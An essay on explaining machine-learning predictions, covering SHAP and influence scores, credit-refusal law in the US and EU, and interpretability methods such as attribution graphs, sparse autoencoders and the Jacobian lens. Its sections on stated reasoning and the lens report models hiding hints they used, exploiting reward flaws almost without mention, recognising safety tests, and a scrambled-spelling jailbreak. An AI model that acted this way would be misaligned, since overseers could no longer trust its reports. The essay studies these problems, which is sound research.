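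This objection affects the claims about single criteria more than the main result. When Liu and colleagues broadened the criteria together, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a simulation of lung-cancer trials in which the hazard ratio varied little between combinations of criteria. If it varies little across all combinations, there are no large effects for an average to hide. An exact Shapley calculation already includes the hazard ratio with all criteria but one, so researchers could report that figure next to the Shapley value.

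The records may be a bigger problem. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* applied a revised version of the method to nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using two American databases. The advice on whether to drop a criterion from a given trial could depend on the database. The records also didn't reproduce the trials' results. In the nine trials, the hazard ratio for disease progression or death was between 0.37 and 0.79. When the researchers imitated the trials with one of the databases, applying every original criterion that the records allowed them to check, the ratio was above 1 in five of the nine, though with wide margins of error. An explanation of those ratios could therefore describe the records perfectly and still be wrong about the next trial.

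### Who uses the scores, and for what

Influence scores mostly serve the people who build models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Among organisations that already explained individual predictions, influence scores were the most common method, usually as Shapley values. The main users were engineers, who used the scores to check a model before release. Experts such as loan officers and content moderators came next, and explanations rarely went to the people affected by the decisions.

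Organisations generally judged an explanation by whether it matched their experts' beliefs, and some had experts review explanations before users saw them. Mismatches between explanations and expert beliefs can help engineers by giving them something to investigate. But a review that removes odd-looking explanations would also remove a faithful one that revealed the model's reliance on a shortcut.

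Bhatt and colleagues also report that organisations evaluated the scores for loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators by completeness. This criterion checks that the scores add up correctly, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete scores can leave a loan officer unable to tell whether a higher income would help the applicant.

These interviews are from 2019, before large language models spread, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed also came only from technology and finance companies, so neither set of interviews shows how common the tools are today.

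The statistician Christoph Molnar defends the use of feature-influence explanations in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post in his newsletter Mindful Modeler. He criticises what he calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these tools until researchers have defined exactly what the tools measure. He points out that SHAP reproduces the coefficients of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. In his experience, different methods also usually give a coherent picture of the same model.

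Both arguments are weak for deep networks. Linear and additive models are the easy cases, and Molnar says that interactions make the scores harder to interpret. Tools can also agree but all miss the real effects, as they did in the GPT-2 experiment. His case is more convincing for developers who follow up what they find. If a score points to the wrong feature, the developer loses the time it takes to change that feature and rerun the model. The greater danger is that a developer sees a reasonable-looking chart and stops checking. Kaur and colleagues found that practitioners with static charts spent far less time on their task.

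Molnar accepts that people should stop using a tool that does more harm than good. But he thinks it is hardly feasible to find out whether a tool does, because that would require a representative sample of real uses and a way to measure success. Published cases can't replace such a sample, because no one writes a paper about a shortcut that a map misses and nobody finds in another way. The aeroplane shortcut was reported only because the researchers tried a second method after looking at the maps. The cases therefore show that scores can help people find faults, but not how often they do.

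In a comment on a blog post by Jessica Hullman, someone who had written a thesis on decision software in acute care said they had not met a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure. The commenter said clinicians usually stopped using such tools after a month or two.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. One company told Bhatt and colleagues that it needed model explanations so it could give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions.

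If a lender explains a refusal by listing the features with the most negative influence scores, the reasons can depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank uses its linear formula, 1 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt, and approves scores of 3.5 or more. The applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $10,000 scores 3.2 and is refused. With a baseline of no income and no debt, the lender would name debt as the reason. With the typical applicant as the baseline, both features count in her favour, so the lender would have no reasons to list. Changing the inputs gives a more useful answer, because it shows that she would have reached 3.5 with $6,000 more income or $3,750 less debt.

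Scores can also omit the reason that matters most to an applicant. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino describe the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. An influence tool scores only the model's inputs, so it would never list gender. An investigator has to compare the limits given to similar men and women to find such a difference.

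Banks check their own models under separate guidance. When Bhatt and colleagues did their interviews, financial firms audited models under SR 11-7, American guidance from 2011. The guidance covered whether a model was conceptually sound, and data scientists saw explanation tools as one way to examine this. They also wanted to measure how small changes to the inputs affected the output, which tests the model directly.

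*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced on 17 April that the three federal banking agencies were replacing the 2011 guidance. The new version still discusses conceptual soundness, testing and monitoring, but it sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), though the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use both.

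### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this included an explanation of the individual decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that the regulation mentions a right to "an explanation" only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding in the way the articles are.

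The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, answered much of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, a 2023 judgment in another case had established that such a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". This doesn't explain her score unless she also knows what value the formula assigned to each fact. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive those values, the formula, and the ranges within which different data get the same value.

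According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her only an algorithm is not enough. The court adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

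Influence scores meet these requirements only in part. If they are faithful, they can help show which data mattered. But a list of scores doesn't describe the procedure behind a deep network's prediction, and SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores can't reliably show what the network would have predicted from different data. The press release doesn't prescribe a technique, so a company could test this by rerunning the model on changed data, with or without influence scores.

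The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. Bordt and colleagues read the draft as requiring these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, which is a weaker duty than explaining each decision to the person concerned. Article 86 of the final text, adopted in 2024, also gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems the right to ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Influence scores can't provide all of this because they cover only the model's output. If a bank employee sees a risk score and refuses a loan, the explanation must also cover how the employee used that score.

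### Providers with something to lose

Whether an explanation helps also depends on what its provider wants. Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the explanation to be accurate, as when engineers debug their own model or a company develops a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the two sides have opposing interests, as when an applicant may use an explanation to challenge a bank's refusal and the bank therefore has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. The same bank can be in both settings, because its engineers need to know the model's faults while its lawyers may not want customers to know about them.

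A cooperative provider can still give a misleading explanation, because the scores cover only features in the data. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a disease caused by smoking. If the data include patients' ages but not whether they smoke, an explanation may make age look like the cause.

When a bank and an applicant have opposing interests, the applicant can't assume that the bank's explanation is true. Researchers have shown repeatedly that providers can manipulate the explanations these tools produce. Explanations can build trust between people who deal with each other repeatedly, because someone who gives false reasons eventually loses credibility. But an applicant usually receives one explanation of one refusal and can't test it. Even an honest bank has to choose between explanations, as the example of the refused applicant shows, and the mathematics doesn't require it to choose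 the one most useful to her.

Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the researchers behind this argument, repeated it in a 2023 talk. Hullman, who reported on the talk, concludes that laws guaranteeing a right to an explanation fail to account for it. That conclusion seems too strong after the 2025 ruling, because a required statement of how different data would have changed the result is easier to check than a list of scores. If a bank says that $6,000 more income would have led to approval, an examiner with access to the model can test this by entering the higher income.

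Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. If society is unwilling to leave any discretion to the provider, they see no alternative to banning models that people can't read and requiring simpler ones. Otherwise, whether such a model is acceptable depends on how well outsiders can audit it, which they describe as an open research question.

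European law gives outsiders some of the access they would need. A company that wants to keep information about its scoring method secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The GDPR also lets the authority demand all the information it needs for its work. The authority might use that power to find out what the model outputs for altered applications, which an applicant can't do on her own.

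## Other ways to explain a complex model's prediction

Influence scores relate a network's input to its output but leave out the steps in between. They can measure the influence of a word in the prompt, but not of an intermediate result that the network computed. Many researchers therefore now study the network's internal computations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Others rely on the reasoning that a language model writes out, trace predictions back to the training data, or build models designed to be understandable.

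| Approach | What it explains | How researchers check it | Largest model in the main studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts are active inside the network | Strengthen or remove a concept and measure the output | Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 |
| Attribution graph | The internal steps that led to one token | Suppress or swap steps in the original network | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Jacobian lens | Which words the model is disposed to say, now or later | Swap or remove the words internally | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
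| Stated reasoning | The model's own account of an answer | Insert a hint and see whether the model mentions it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Tracing to training examples | Which training texts made an output more likely | Retrain without them, in small models | 52 billion parameters |
| Readable language models | The complete mechanism for a simple task | Switch off everything else, then only the mechanism | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

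Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of the Claude and GPT models in the table.

### More concepts than neurons

A network's individual units, or neurons, are hard to interpret one at a time because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

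Suppose a network has only two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It could give each concept its own pattern of activity.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for a single concept, but we can still tell the patterns apart. We can measure how much "law" is present by multiplying the activity by law's pattern, neuron by neuron, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. For a text about law, the activity is (−0.5, 0.87). The total is 1 for law and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so both of those are set to 0.

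If law and rain are both present, the activity is (−1, 0), and the method gives 0.5 for each and 0 for dogs. It finds the right concepts, but at half strength. If all three are present, their patterns cancel out and the method finds nothing. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once.

In a real network, nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from recordings of the network's activity. It tries to rebuild each recording $x$ from components with strengths $a_i \ge 0$ and patterns $v_i$, while keeping most of the strengths at zero. In the simplest version, training minimises

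$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i .$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activity, the second penalises active components, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If each concept occurs rarely, giving each its own component is a way to rebuild the activity with a low penalty.

The autoencoder that Xie and Al-Moubayed used on GPT-2 Small has 32,768 components for a layer with 768 activation values. People label a component by reading the texts on which it is most active. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that this shows when the component is active but not how it affects the output. In their experiment, SHAP scores for such components also predicted these effects poorly.

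### How an attribution graph works

A list of active concepts doesn't show how one led to another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic connect the concepts in an attribution graph, which traces a single output token back through the network.

1. They replace the layers that are hard to read. Between its attention layers, a transformer has layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what these layers do with components that are rarely active. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million components, of which about 235 are active at each token.
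2. They correct the replacement for one prompt. Left alone, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The software therefore adds back whatever the replacement got wrong, as "error nodes", and copies the attention weights from the original model. The outputs then match exactly.
3. They score each connection between components. With the attention weights fixed, the input to each component is a weighted sum of the activity of earlier ones. The score of a connection is $a_s w_{st}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier component and $w_{st}$ is the weight between the two.
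4. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.
5. They label the remaining components and group similar ones by hand.
6. They suppress groups of components in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Step 3 uses the same arithmetic as the linear loan score. If a "Texas" component has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" component has a weight of 0.6, the connection's score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. All the scores leading into "say Austin" add up to its input. These scores are exact for the corrected replacement. The complications are now in the thresholds that decide whether a component is active, the error nodes and the fixed attention weights.

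For the pruning, the software scales the absolute scores into each component so that they add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix $M$. The total influence of one component on another is then the corresponding entry in

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots,$$

where $M$ covers the direct connections, $M^2$ the paths with two steps, and so on. The software keeps the components with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine tenths of them, and the explained share of the behaviour falls by about 20%. In one graph, 55 nodes were left.

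To test whether these influences are real, Ameisen and colleagues removed single components from the original model and measured the effect on later ones. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model correctly completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

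In the graph, components for "Dallas" activate components for "Texas". The "Texas" components and components for saying the name of a capital together activate components for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step, so the model used both routes at once.

The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" components weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" components with "California" components taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

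SHAP or Integrated Gradients can score only the words in the prompt, such as "Dallas" and "capital". "Texas" isn't one of them, so they can't show whether the model used it as an intermediate step. A model that had memorised the answer could get the same scores as one that worked it out. The swap to California also shows counterfactual behaviour, namely what the model outputs when the intermediate step changes.

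### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those prompts, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does.

The method's biggest gap is that it can't explain why the model drew on one part of the text and not another, because it copies the attention weights from the original model. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked the model which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to components that are active on a correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step a user would want explained.

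Another problem is that nobody can interpret error nodes, which stand for everything the replacement failed to reproduce. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its cause. The replacement learned from ordinary text, so it is likely to be worst on unusual inputs, which are often the ones a safety investigator cares about.

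The graphs also show only active components, although inactive ones can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" components that are suppressed when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model made up an answer, an investigator needs to know why these components were inactive.

The components may also be narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no component that was active on all of them. To get around this, they group related components by hand, which takes time and depends on individual judgement.

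The interventions are convincing for the model's final output, but less so for the intermediate steps. The usual procedure holds the early layers at their altered values, so some of the predicted effects in those layers appear automatically. The researchers also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. In a more general comparison of the replacement model with the original, a change had similar effects in both one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

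Other groups can now test these claims. Anthropic released its software for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Do sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a task that is useful apart from explaining the model. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, even when the user had added a jailbreak (text designed to get around the model's refusals). The test requests came from different sources than the training requests and included new jailbreaks.

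The researchers compared two kinds of detector. One was a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. The other used only a few components of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected the second to work better on new jailbreaks, because a detector based on a few meaningful concepts should be harder to evade than one based on thousands of raw numbers.

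Instead, the linear probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time on the new requests. No single component could fit the training data. About 20 components together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did slightly worse on activity that the autoencoder had rebuilt than on the original activity, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

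The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best components for separating the two kinds of request responded to question marks. The researchers then found that all the harmful requests were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. Developers use influence scores to look for this kind of shortcut. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well.

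Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still consider them useful for exploring data and models, but think the field has invested too much in them.

In an exchange about these results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that detection is a poor test. Even an autoencoder that split the activity perfectly into concepts might not give a better detector, because "harmful" may depend on many concepts at once. A linear probe also doesn't explain the model, since it gives a classification without showing how the model reached it. Marks finds cases where people use their understanding of the components more promising. In an earlier experiment, his team removed a model's reliance on gender by deleting components they recognised as gender-related, without needing labelled data about gender. But he concedes that deleting gendered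 words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than the team had thought.

DeepMind's researchers replied that they changed plans because of several failed applications, and that a complete and accurate list of concepts should have come closer to the probe's performance. The size of the gap suggests that these autoencoders miss something about harmful requests. It doesn't show that the components they do find are wrong, and the Dallas experiment would be hard to explain if they were. When these components are used to explain a prediction, the list of active concepts may be incomplete, so a concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model isn't using that concept.

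### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different way to read a model's internal activity, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens doesn't need a second network. It measures how a small change in the activity at layer $\ell$ would affect the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

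$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the fraction is a table of slopes. Multiplying the current activity by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores, as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. The slopes are averaged over many prompts because those from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency with how it uses a concept in that one text.

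When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens listed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, and also "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in the answer. In other cases, the lens listed words about a bug in a program the model was reading, or about a hidden instruction in a search result.

The researchers compare these words to a theory of human consciousness, in which a small "global workspace" holds the thoughts that a person can report and reason with. Their evidence concerns how the model functions, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. When they suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens listed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing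 these words from the model's activity could bring out harmful behaviour that it hadn't shown before. Anthropic also published outside commentary that it had invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The contributors include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory.

A list of words is much easier to read than a graph with dozens of nodes, but it explains less. It shows which words the model is disposed to output, without tracing them back to parts of the prompt or forward to the answer. An investigator still has to swap or remove a word inside the model to find out whether it affected the answer. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, unless the user extends it, and its lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

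### The model's own account of its reasoning

Users can ask a language model to explain its answer, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This needs no special software and works on any language model. But Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether the reasoning users see matches how the model produced the answer.

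Addition gives a simple example of a mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combined to give 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which isn't what the trace showed.

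Attribution graphs take too much work to check many answers this way, so researchers usually insert a hint into the prompt and see whether the model follows it without saying so. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with hints in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they rearranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Wrong hints lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the hint.

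In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark from the user or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. They asked each question with and without the hint, then measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned the hint when the model had switched to the hinted answer. They also corrected this rate for answers that change by chance.

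Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but for Claude it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings, each with a flaw that gave high rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on over 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

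These rates are too low to conclude that a model ignored something just because its reasoning doesn't mention it. But a model can easily use a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried hints that the model could use only after some calculation, and found that the written reasoning almost always revealed them. So the reasoning is better evidence when the model needs it to solve the problem, because the steps it writes down are then part of the computation. For easy questions, the written reasoning may be an argument for an answer the model had already reached.

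Rates also differ between models. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, also in 2025, asked models pairs of questions such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that answers yes to both must have argued for at least one false conclusion. They found a clear pattern of such contradictions in 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test needs no planted hint, but it would miss a bias that doesn't produce contradictions.

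The newest evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which sometimes lists words about being tested or about manipulating someone when the model's written output mentions neither. Researchers can use it to look for omissions in the written reasoning without planting a hint. It can't prove that the reasoning is complete, because the lens also misses concepts.

### Training examples behind a prediction

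Another way to explain an output is to find the training examples that led to it. Suppose a simple model predicts the average of three past cases, with values of 2, 4 and 9. Its prediction is 5. Without the third case, the prediction would have been 3, so that case raised it by 2.

Retraining a large network without each example in turn would take far too long. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed estimating the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. Removing the example $z$ from $n$ training examples changes the output by roughly

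$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The two gradients measure how the output $f(x)$ and the error $L(z)$ on the example change with each of the network's weights. $H$ measures how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. For the three cases above, the formula gives a drop of 1.3, while the true drop is 2. In this simple model, the difference shrinks as the number of examples grows.

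In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that the estimates for deep networks often disagree with actual retraining, partly because training stops before the weights have fully settled. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an efficient version of the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential texts often shared only some words with the output in the smaller models, but were more often related to it in meaning in the largest. The researchers could not retrain a model of that size to confirm the scores.

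A simpler tool, OLMoTrace from the Allen Institute for AI, searches several trillion tokens of training data for exact phrases in a model's answer. It works with a model of 32 billion parameters because the institute publishes that model's training data. It can show that a false claim also occurs in a particular document, but not that the document caused the model to repeat it. Both methods can help a developer find bad data, but they don't show a loan applicant what she could change.

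### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because then people could just use the explanation as the model. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

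She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, many different models usually fit about equally well, and she expects at least one of them to be simple. In one of her examples, a short list of rules predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as the commercial system COMPAS, which can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone affected can read these rules and object to the use of age or sex, which would be difficult with a list of SHAP scores.

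Her case is strongest for tables such as loan applications, where Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison also showed additive models doing fairly well. For images, Rudin and others have built networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training data. Users can see each comparison, but a deep network still computes the similarity. Chatbots have no readable substitute, so for language the question is whether the network itself can be made simpler.

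In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy.

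The mechanism for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another detects whether it is single or double. Later, an attention unit copies the opening mark's type to the end of the string. The network could still do the task when the researchers fixed all the parts outside such a mechanism at their average values, but its performance collapsed when they disabled only the mechanism.

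Another mechanism let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets must close a list, the network averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, a list within a list has two open brackets and an average of 0.2, while a plain list has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has dropped to 0.1, and the network should mistake it for a plain list. When the researchers tried longer lists, the network failed on them, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting errors on new inputs is a much harder test of an explanation than accounting for a known output.

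This method still has limited reach. Gao and colleagues worked for about a day on each of the three mechanisms they interpreted in detail, all chosen for their apparent simplicity. Sparse networks are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such networks will ever match the most capable models. Keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. As an alternative, the researchers trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with connections translating between the two at every layer, so that the sparse network could help explain the ordinary one. They describe these results as preliminary.

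More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of whole mechanisms. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary networks. The only ordinary network from outside the project was Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million parameters.
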